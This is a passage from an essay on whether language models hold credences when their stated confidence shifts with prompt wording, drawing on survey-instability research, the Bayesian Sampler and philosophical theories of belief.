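Noise makes the test harder to apply to language models. Suppose the noisy precise model chooses between the ticket and 70 cents in cash, and takes the ticket half the time. Adding one cent to the ticket, whether or not it wins, raises that rate only to 54 per cent, and detecting the change would take more than a thousand trials of each offer. Adding 5 cents raises the rate to 69 per cent, and 10 cents to 84. For the imprecise model, the ticket is worth between 50 and 80 cents, so adding less than 20 cents doesn't make it clearly better than the cash. Researchers should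 try a series of improvements and see whether the rate climbs steadily or stays flat and then jumps. They should also check that the model always prefers the improved ticket to the original when it sees both, because otherwise it may have overlooked the extra money.

### Narrowing with evidence

If a range reflects missing evidence, supplying the evidence should narrow it. Evidence that simply makes a claim more likely is a poor test of this, because it can add the same amount to the log odds of every value in the range. The range then narrows in percentage points only because all the values are closer to 100. A better test uses evidence that leaves the middle of the range where it was. Suppose a credal set for an untested coin runs from 10 to 90 per cent for heads, and each member treats its starting opinion as worth two tosses. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the range is 49 to 51 per cent.

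Relevant evidence can widen a range as well as narrow it. This happens in dilation, and it can happen when evidence conflicts. In an example from Lyon, a friend says that an urn of 100 balls contains 30 to 60 blue ones, and a more trustworthy friend then says that the first was lying. The range for blue narrows after the first report and widens again after the second. An experiment on models should therefore test relevant, irrelevant and conflicting passages separately, and compare the spread of replies across the same wordings each time.

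In Yang and colleagues' letter-string task and Manchingal and colleagues' test with corrupted facts, the ranges responded to the evidence as the imprecise reading predicts. But those ranges came from the model's own statements and from differently trained adapters, not from rewording a question, so neither study directly tests a spread across prompts.

Even if the spread across wordings did narrow in the same way, the model could still have a precise credence. Different wordings may lead a model to recall different information, as if each prompt had shown it one more toss of the coin. One extra toss changes a precise credence a lot when the coin is untested and hardly at all after 100 tosses. The replies would therefore converge as evidence accumulated, even though the model had a single credence in each conversation. Trading offers could help distinguish the two cases, because a model with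 a precise credence would still either buy or sell at almost any price.

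## What do unstable human judgements show about unstable model confidence?

People also change their answers when an interviewer repeats or rewords a question. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether these people hold opinions that surveys measure badly or have no opinion at all. Their arguments apply well to language models, although survey questions are mostly about what people favour, not how probable they think something is.

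### Three explanations of an unstable answer

Researchers interviewed the same American voters about public policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the political scientist Philip Converse analysed the answers in 1964. According to the review *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), answers to the same question two years apart had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5. The correlations over four years were typically just as high, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made them lower. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and the rest had none, and that those without opinions answered at random to hide their ignorance or to oblige the interviewer. This model fitted the answers about the government's role in electric power and housing almost perfectly. It fitted the answers to the other questions less well, as if a few people had really changed their minds.

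The question format may explain some of Converse's random answers. Smith cites experiments in which offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of people who chose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. A prompt that requires a model to give a probability also leaves out this option.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and response categories. Suppose people's opinions never change but account for only 40 per cent of the variance in their answers, and the rest is independent error. The correlation between answers in any two interviews is then 0.4, however far apart the interviews are. Achen also found only slight differences across the population in how well people understood the questions, which would be surprising if ignorance caused the instability.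 However, later studies that measured political knowledge directly found steadier answers among better-informed people.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) cite those later studies to support a different explanation. They argue that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues but do have a store of "considerations", or reasons to favour one side. People answer by averaging the considerations that come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they thought about recently. For example, one teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis, but cuts in June because government was too big.

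If 80 per cent of someone's considerations favour one side and each answer depends on just one of them, two answers will differ 32 per cent of the time. If each answer instead depends on the majority of three considerations, two answers will differ 19 per cent of the time. People who think of more considerations should therefore be more consistent.

Zaller and Feldman tested the theory in 1987 by interviewing 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and also asked what came to mind. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer both times in 87 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the question, compared with 50 to 59 per cent for those whose remarks were evenly split. This comparison is partly circular, because people who switch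 sides will naturally give reasons for both. When interviewers asked for thoughts before the answer, the figures were 73 to 88 per cent and 54 to 63 per cent. The difference was smaller but still in the predicted direction, though only 7 to 16 people per question were evenly split.

### What would tell the explanations apart

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), Jenke and King estimated how often people change their answers to two-option questions by asking the same question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned having seen a question twice. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent of people changed their answer. In data from 1948, the figure was between 11 and 33 per cent.

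Very different populations could produce that 23 per cent. Perhaps 46 per cent of people guess at random, so half of them change their answer, and everyone else is perfectly consistent. Or perhaps everyone leans towards one answer and gives it 87 per cent of the time.

A third interview can't separate these possibilities if each person's answers are independent and their leaning stays the same. Someone who leans towards yes is as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes, so the direction of the switch doesn't help predict the next answer. In either population, people who switched between the first two interviews will repeat their second answer half the time. Converse's model predicts this lack of correlation, but for yes-or-no answers, a model in which everyone has an opinion predicts it too.

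A fourth interview would help show whether people who switched answers between the first two were guessing or whether everyone has the same strength of leaning. The switchers' third and fourth answers should agree 50 per cent of the time if they are guessing, and 77 per cent of the time if everyone leans equally strongly.

Jenke and King instead tried to remove the suspected causes. They compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions. Instability rose slightly for two questions and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. They also asked the same lead-in question first on both occasions, which should bring similar considerations to mind each time, but this also made almost no difference. These results count against vague wording and shifting considerations as the main causes, although one lead-in question can't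 control everything a person thinks of.

Their explanation is that human choice is partly random even when people know what they believe. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave no other information, and asked for votes for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right on each vote, but 45 per cent of respondents did not do so. Across eight such experiments the average was 50.5 per cent. Some people may have split their votes on purpose, so this is not quite the same as changing one's answer to a repeated question.

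Smolin and Wilder apply similar reasoning to models, arguing that contradictory answers don't by themselves rule out beliefs, because people contradict themselves too. But the success of their predictions doesn't favour Achen's account over Zaller and Feldman's. Someone with no fixed opinion but a stable store of considerations also gives answers that vary around a stable average, and a single number can predict them quite well. A model's outputs agree better after the same reasoning, which fits Zaller and Feldman's account particularly well because the reasoning fixes which considerations the model uses.

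### When wording moves people

Random variation can't explain why changes in wording shift many people's answers in the same direction. In a Cold War survey that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73 per cent when interviewers had already asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that changing how questions framed an issue altered support in only two of the four areas tested. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, mention the argument that many such effects come from new information.

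In the best-known framing experiment, published by Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these participants, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, and that the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option. Participants were assigned a version at random, so at least half would presumably have chosen differently under the other wording. This doesn't show that their credences changed, because the experiment measured choices, and the wording may also have conveyed information, as discussed earlier.

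Tversky and Koehler's *support theory* (1994) holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. In one experiment, students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent on average. When natural causes were *unpacked*, or split into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the estimates added up to 73 per cent, although the three cases cover exactly the same deaths.

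Support theory also predicts that the judged probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Someone could therefore pass the negation test and still give three or more alternatives probabilities that add up to more than 1.

### How noise turns into bias

Averaging many replies helps only if their errors average zero, and an estimate based on a few random samples can be biased even if the samples are fair. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, describe a theory of human judgement called the *Bayesian Sampler*. A person has an underlying probability p for an event, but has no direct access to it. They imagine N cases, in each of which the event happens with probability p, and combine the result with a prior assumption that counts as b further cases in which it happens and b in which it doesn't. Their average estimate is

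(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 10 and b = 1, an underlying probability of 0.9 gives an average estimate of 10/12, or 0.83. A probability of 0.1 gives 0.17, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. The prior is sensible when there are few samples. If an event happens in all ten imagined cases, 0.92 is a more reasonable estimate than 1. But the prior pulls every new estimate towards 0.5, so averaging repeated replies gives 0.83 rather than 0.9.

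The negation test can't detect this pull or a push towards the extremes, but the pull shows up with three alternatives. Underlying probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become estimates of 0.58, 0.33 and 0.17, which add up to 1.08. For the same reason, the estimates for three cases judged separately add up to more than the estimate for the event they make up. A sampler with b = 1 and about 11 samples would produce the 15-point gap in the students' estimates.

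The theory also predicts how much repeated estimates should vary. The variance is

Np(1 − p) / (N + 2b)²

In the example, the standard deviation is 13 percentage points when p is 0.5 and 8 when p is 0.9. So in the proposed comparison between a fair coin and a claim with little evidence, a model that had to estimate the coin's chances by sampling would vary more in its replies about the coin than about almost anything else. If its replies about the coin hardly vary, the model is probably using the stated chance instead of sampling, and it may still sample when it judges other claims.

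### The same patterns in models

Zhu and Griffiths looked for these patterns in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old. They asked for probabilities of 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics, along with combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". The instructions allowed only a number in reply. The answers should satisfy identities such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

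Each term contains the same upward shift of b/(N + 2b), so adding two terms and subtracting one leaves one shift. In the example with ten samples, the total should average 0.08. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus signs should average zero, and those with two extra plus signs should average twice as much as those with one. Human answers follow this pattern, and the models' answers did too. Larger models' totals deviated less from zero. Repeated answers also varied most when their average was near one half, as the theory predicts.

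This is weaker evidence for sampling than it may seem. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who always answered 0.5 would produce similar deviations, but no variation between repeated answers. A rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples and there is no prior, also fits the results. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training to predict the next word leads models to act like a Bayesian Sampler, but their derivation assumes exchangeability, which may not hold for individual tokens.

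*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests a different identity on much newer models. Seven models each read records, such as the inspection log of a faulty machine, and estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate conversations, they estimated the probability of each possible hidden cause and the probability of the event given each cause. Averaging the event's probabilities given each cause, weighted by the probabilities of the causes, should reproduce the direct estimate. The difference in log odds averaged 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, both less than two percentage points, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

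Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average difference, 0.26, and varied about equally between wordings. With the noise removed, the difference was 0.11 for GLM, which is compatible with zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over wordings would therefore help GLM much more than Gemini. Because each wording got one reply, the noise also includes chance variation between runs.

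On average, the direct answers were higher than the combined ones for Claude Haiku 5.5 and lower for Gemini. Both results are consistent with a common pull towards one half, because for this identity the pull can make the direct answer either higher or lower than the combined one. Suppose a cause has a probability of 0.8, and the event has a probability of 0.9 with that cause and 0.3 without it. The correct answer is 0.78. With ten samples and b = 1, the direct answer averages 0.73 and the combined one 0.71. If the cause had a probability of 0.2 instead, the direct answer would be lower than the combined one. A better check for the pull is whether the probabilities of three rival causes add up to more than 1. Potash reports that such totals were right almost everywhere, which is evidence against a pull this strong on these questions.

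Other researchers have given models the survey questions themselves. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues changed questions in ways that shift people's answers, for example by reversing the order of the options or replacing "allow" with "forbid". The nine models generally did not shift as people do, especially after training on human preferences. The models also reacted to changes, such as typing errors, that make little difference to people. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (2025), Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier gave nine models questions from the World Values Survey. All nine favoured the last option to some degree. Larger models were generally steadier, but paraphrasing still changed their answers.

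So models reproduce some human effects, miss others and show some that people don't. We can't assume that an explanation of why people's answers vary also holds for models, even where the numbers are similar.

### A model can forget

Researchers measuring instability in people need respondents who have forgotten the question but learned nothing relevant since they first answered it. A model in a fresh conversation meets both conditions, provided the software carries no memory over. Researchers can ask it about one claim a thousand times, so they don't need another round of interviews to find out whether it is guessing. They can directly see the difference between a claim it says yes to in 87 per cent of runs and one it says yes to in 50 per cent.

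They can also remove the randomness of sampling, for example by choosing the most probable token every time. If confidence still changes with the wording, the wording must be causing the change, not the kind of randomness that Jenke and King attribute to people. The comparison with human noise then doesn't excuse the change.

But forgetting also makes the comparison with people less direct. A person who has thought about foreign aid can remember the conclusion, notice later that it conflicts with another opinion, and resolve the conflict. A model that starts afresh every time can't do this between conversations, so its answers in a hundred conversations are more like those of a hundred people with the same education than like one person's answers over a year. If each conversation is a separate believer, variation among them is weak evidence that any one of them lacks a settled credence.

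### A model has read about people

Models learn from text written by people, whose judgements show framing effects and incoherent probabilities. Their training data probably includes many descriptions of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. A model that chose the certain option 72 per cent of the time in one version and 22 per cent in the other might be reproducing the experiment's published result. A human-like bias is therefore poor evidence that a model forms its judgements the way people do.

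Unfamiliar questions would reduce this problem, as with Ellsberg's urn, and so would testing the sampling theory's predictions about bias and variation together, since the same N and b should account for both. With N = 10 and b = 1, replies that average 83 per cent should have a standard deviation of about 8 points. A model that had only learned to avoid extreme numbers could show the same bias with almost no variation.

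The text also comes from many people. Suppose 70 per cent of those who write about a claim are certain it is true and the rest are certain it is false. A model that imitated them in these proportions would affirm the claim in 70 of 100 runs, although none of the writers had a credence of 0.7. The model's answers would vary because people disagree with each other, whereas Converse, Achen, and Zaller and Feldman try to explain why one person's answers vary.

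Researchers could test whether the model is imitating individual writers by starting every conversation with the same passage by one author, on a related topic but with no evidence about the claim. If the model then gave nearly the same answer in every run, and the opposite answer when the passage came from an author in the other camp, the original 70 per cent would reflect the mix of writers. If the answers stayed near 70 per cent with either passage, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

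## How unstable can confidence be before there is no credence to attribute?

About a quarter of people change their answer when a survey repeats a question, but few would conclude that none of them has an opinion. How much a language model's confidence can vary before the model has no credence depends on what a credence is, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted.

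In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks a model how confident it is in two claims, using the same 20 wordings for both, and averages many runs of each wording so that sampling error hardly matters. For the claim that the Rio Grande is longer than the Danube, the averages range evenly from 60 to 70 per cent. For the claim that an obscure poet was born before 1850, they range evenly from 10 to 90 per cent. In log odds, the spread is 0.44 for the rivers and 4.4 for the poet. A prompt bias shifts the log odds of every claim by the same amount, so unless something cancels it in the river claim, it explains at most a tenth of the spread for the poet, and the rest comes from interaction between claim and wording.

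### Credence as what predicts behaviour

*Interpretationism* holds that a system has a belief if attributing the belief makes sense of its behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. For example, a programmer might decide that Gemini is confused because it thinks a project uses one package manager when the project uses another. The attribution is useful because the programmer then knows what to add to the prompt.

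On this account, instability matters only if it makes predictions inaccurate. Suppose that under each wording the model buys a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true whenever the price is below the probability it states, and that prices are spread evenly between zero and one dollar. An interpreter who attributes a credence of 0.65 in the river claim will mispredict about 2.5 per cent of the model's choices, and one who attributes 0.5 in the poet claim will mispredict about 20 per cent. Errors occur only when the price falls between the attributed credence and the probability the model states. The error rate is a quarter of the width of the range of stated probabilities, so an interpreter who accepts 5 per cent errors can tolerate a range of 20 points.

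Whether to attribute a credence also depends on how much doing so improves predictions of the model's choices. An interpreter who knew nothing about the model's views and assumed 0.5 for everything would mispredict 15 per cent of the choices on the rivers and 20 per cent on the poet. Attributing 0.65 for the rivers removes most of those errors, but attributing 0.5 for the poet removes none, because the interpreter had already assumed 0.5.

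Predictions also depend on the desires we attribute to the model. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) describes the general problem as working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from the physical facts about them. Smith and colleagues think this is harder for language models than for animals, whose drives we can usually guess. For example, a model may refuse a bet out of caution rather than doubt. But when Smolin and Wilder stated the stakes, one latent number per case predicted the strongest models' decisions well.

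### Whether there is a fact about which belief it is

Smith and colleagues add that several attributions may predict behaviour equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct. Their example is a person who arrives at work without a keycard and says it is at home. The person might believe that it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, or something less specific. Smith and colleagues doubt that there must be a deeper truth about which of these the person believes, but they don't conclude that beliefs are meaningless.

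For the river claim, it matters little whether we attribute a credence of 0.64 or 0.66, because the two lead to different predictions only for tickets that cost between 64 and 66 cents. The choice matters much more for the poet, where credences of 0.2 and 0.8 lead to different predictions at 60 per cent of prices, and each fits the replies to some wordings. This indeterminacy also differs from Levi's indeterminate credence, which is a definite state of the believer that contains many probabilities.

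A realist about beliefs can reply that two descriptions may predict equally well even though only one is true. This reply is more promising for language models than for people, because researchers can look inside a model for the state that would show which description is true.

### Credence as an internal state

On *representational* accounts, a model has a credence only if some internal state represents the degree of belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for such a state, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

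- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly be right about matters on which we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence.** The state should roughly obey the rules of logic or probability, cover combinations of claims such as "A and B", and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without a change of meaning.
- **Uniformity.** One method of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
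- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces an answer.

Prompt dependence most directly threatens coherence. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested other researchers' truth probes. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", even after some retraining on other negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

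However, the criteria apply to the model's internal state, which may stay the same while its replies vary. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 for the poet claim under every wording, while the model's stated confidence ranges from 10 to 90 per cent. The state is coherent, but it is unclear whether the model uses it. If the probe's reading instead varies with the replies, the model may well be using the state, but the state is incoherent.

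Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state. In a toy example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If someone shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the representation. For the poet, a researcher could push the internal reading from 0.5 towards 0.9. If stated confidence rose under all 20 wordings, the model would be using one steady state, with each wording also influencing the reply. On a representational account, the model could therefore have a credence even if its replies ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, as long as the state behind them did not vary that widely.

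Prompt-dependence threatens the other criteria less. Accuracy is an average over many settled facts, so a few erratic claims hardly affect it. Uniformity concerns subject matter rather than wording, though a probe that needed retraining for every prompt format would fail in a similar way. Marks and Tegmark, whom Herrmann and Levinstein cite, provide some weak evidence against uniformity. They found that the direction representing truth in a model's activations could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, and allow that a model without it might still track the truth piecemeal.

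Keeling and Street object that a probe could predict truth equally well from something like a desire, if the model's desires happened to correlate with the facts. The use test partly answers this, since making a belief false should generally make the model worse at its tasks, regardless of its desires. A more basic objection is that a credence may not need its own representation. Smith and colleagues treat an explicit representation as perhaps sufficient for belief but not necessary.

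Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because they thought behaviour offered too little evidence. In 2024 they wrote that language models do not plan for the long term and have no robust way of affecting the world. That description no longer fits models that write and run software. Smith and colleagues suggest studying such agents because researchers can check whether a model's actions contradict its assertions, whereas in plain conversation they can only compare one assertion with another.

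### Credence as a set of dispositions

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a third view, *dispositionalism*, on which believing something means having suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. These can include dispositions to act, to form other mental states and, on some versions, to have conscious experiences. Prompt experiments can't test for conscious experiences, so someone who thinks credence requires a feeling of confidence could deny that the model has a credence even about the rivers.

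The width of the range can mislead, because what matters is how the model responds in normal conditions, just as a jacket's colour is a matter of how it looks in normal light and not under a street lamp. Suppose 18 of the 20 replies about the poet had been between 60 and 70 per cent, with one at 10 and one at 90. The range would be the same, but a dispositionalist could attribute a credence of about 0.65 and look for something abnormal in the other two prompts. In the original case, any band ten points wide contains only about an eighth of the replies, so there is no credence that the model normally tends to report.

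As in the search for a neutral prompt, calling a prompt abnormal requires an independent reason, such as an instruction to play a character. Testing the prompt on other claims, such as the river claim, provides a further check. A prompt that disturbs the replies to most claims may well be abnormal, but if it disturbs only the replies about the poet, the cause is more likely what the model knows about the poet.

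Some prompts may change the dispositions themselves. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this, although convincing evidence could succeed. An instruction to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They take this as a sign that the original prompt had changed what the model believed about itself.

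Follow-up questions could show whether something similar happens with the poet. If the model answers 90 per cent and gives roughly the same figure when the researcher rewords the question later in the same conversation, the opening prompt may have produced a new and fairly stable credence. If its answer falls back to 50, the first reply was a passing effect. The researcher would have to hide the earlier reply from the model, which could otherwise just repeat it.

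### Different credences for different tasks

On the accounts so far, a mind has at most one credence in each claim. On *fragmentation* accounts, it can have several, each available for different purposes. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't think of it. Whether we say simply that Jack believes she lives there or that he doesn't, we mispredict one of his two responses.

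Elga and Rayo describe such a mind with an *access table*, which lists the information available in each kind of situation. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), they put a probability function in each row, and the person acts on the function for their current situation. They credit the idea to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, citing Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). A row can also hold a set of probability functions, so a mind can be both fragmented and imprecise.

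Suppose exam-style wordings of the poet claim got replies of around 85 per cent and conversational wordings got replies of around 15 per cent. A table with one row for each style would describe the model well, however far apart the two values were. But replies within a row should agree, and each row has to obey the rules of probability, so the negation test still applies within it.

The number of rows must also stay small. Elga and Rayo want the situations to be narrow enough to predict behaviour but broad enough to give a systematic description. Suppose the researcher tests 500 claims in the 20 wordings, producing 10,000 average replies. One credence for each claim and one bias for each wording take 520 numbers. A table with two rows takes 1,000. A table with a row for every wording takes 10,000, so it only lists the replies. The evenly spread replies about the poet fit a fragmented mind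 only if some simple grouping of the wordings explains them and also works for other claims.

We can also test the account by letting the model reason before it answers. Most people know the word "dreamt" but struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt" until "dreamt" occurs to them. Elga and Rayo argue that rational people often think in ways that unify their fragments like this. If limited access explains the model's replies about the poet, reasoning first should bring them closer together.

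The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes on his blog that fragmentation models look promising, but that picturing information as stored in separate fragments is a crude simplification. That picture fits language models especially poorly, because they use the same weights for every wording. Elga and Rayo can reply that an access table describes what information is available and when, not how the mind stores it. On the more modest of two approaches they describe, a table doesn't have to be the one true description of a mind, and we judge it by how fruitful it is.

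### Irrational or arational

A system can be irrational only if standards of rationality apply to it. They apply to a person, who is irrational if they hold contradictory beliefs, but not to a toaster, which Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call *arational* in *Are Language Models Rational?*. A system whose replies depend on wording may therefore look irrational when it is arational.

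They argue that base models are arational because beliefs have to aim at truth. Someone who is not the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing that they are, but not by imagining it. A base model's internal states only have to help predict text, which contains many contradictions, so they are not beliefs even if they represent the world. On this view, a base model that gave 60 to 70 per cent for the river claim under every wording would still have no credence in it.

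Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding truthful answers in later training can turn such states into beliefs, and that the norms of coherence then apply. They acknowledge the objection that human raters reward what they *believe* to be true. They define these models' credence in p using the question "Is it the case that p?" The credence is the probability of all the ways of saying yes, divided by the combined probability of all the ways of saying yes or no. If a model gives 0.50 to forms of yes, 0.15 to forms of no and 0.35 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77.

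Under this definition, a model can have a credence however much its confidence varies with the prompt, because only one wording counts. If that wording gives 0.9 for the poet, the credence is 0.9, whatever the other wordings produce. But the definition doesn't solve the earlier problem that nothing about the model singles out one wording.

Their argument for coherence is more useful here. It relies on James Joyce's proof that for any incoherent credences, some coherent alternative is more accurate whatever the facts are. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial. The squared errors add up to 0.34 if the claim is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases.

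The same arithmetic applies to wording. A model that gives the poet claim 0.1 under one wording and 0.9 under another has a total squared error of 0.82, whether the claim is true or false. Giving it 0.5 both times would reduce the total to 0.50. If the wordings carry no evidence and the goal is accuracy, this is a reason for the model not to vary its answer. But this argument assumes that the model has credences and shows only that they are defective.

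Hofweber and colleagues also point out that an incoherent model may be performing one of its tasks well, since it learned from incoherent text. They cite Hase and colleagues, who trained a model from scratch on text with a controlled amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities seemed to track that amount. Hofweber and colleagues think this largely supports the idea that rational norms affect models, though a model that simply learned its data would show the same pattern.

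### One proposition at a time

A model can have a credence about the rivers and none about the poet. Similarly, a commuter may be about 80 per cent sure that the morning train will be late but have no degree of belief about the birth year of a poet they have never heard of.

One objection comes from Donald Davidson. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, he held that a subject has beliefs only if they form a largely coherent system, so an isolated steady number would not be a belief. This is a good reason to test related claims before attributing a credence of 0.65 in the claim about the rivers. For example, its denial should get 30 to 40 per cent, and a reliable table of river lengths should change both figures. Davidson's view doesn't require a credence about the poet, since a largely coherent system can have gaps. But if most claims behaved like the one about the poet, the few steady ones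 might well be accidents.

Steady replies are also weak evidence of a credence if the model gives the same reply to every claim. A researcher can check for this by predicting each reply first from the replies to the same claim under the other 19 wordings, and then from the replies to other claims under the same wording. Suppose predictions from other claims typically miss by 20 points, while predictions from the same claim miss by about 3 points for the rivers and about 23 for the poet. Using replies to the same claim then improves the predictions only for the rivers, which supports attributing a single credence in the river claim only. The model might still have an imprecise credence about the poet, but showing that would require the trading tests described earlier.

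A question effect close to zero across a wide range of claims would count against attributing any credence to the model, provided the researcher has separated out prompt effects and interactions. Suppose the variance in log odds is 0.5 for prompts, 0.8 for interactions, 0.2 for sampling and 0.02 for questions. Only about 1 per cent of the variation would depend on the claim alone. The model's confidence would still respond to particular combinations of claim and wording, but no claim would reliably get more confidence than another.

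A near-zero question effect counts against credences only if the claims differ in how likely a well-informed system would find them. If all 500 claims were that a fair coin will land heads, even a perfect believer would give each one 50 per cent, and the question effect would be zero. Fragmentation can also hide credences. If exam-style wordings get 90 per cent for one claim and 10 for another, and conversational wordings get the reverse, both claims average 50 per cent even though each group of wordings separates them. So the question effect also has to be near zero within every broad group of wordings. A representationalist would also want evidence that no internal state both distinguishes the claims and influences the answers.

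The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study were far from this pattern, at least for the kinds of case they tested. A model could still show it in one subject but not another, so researchers should calculate the split separately for each subject.
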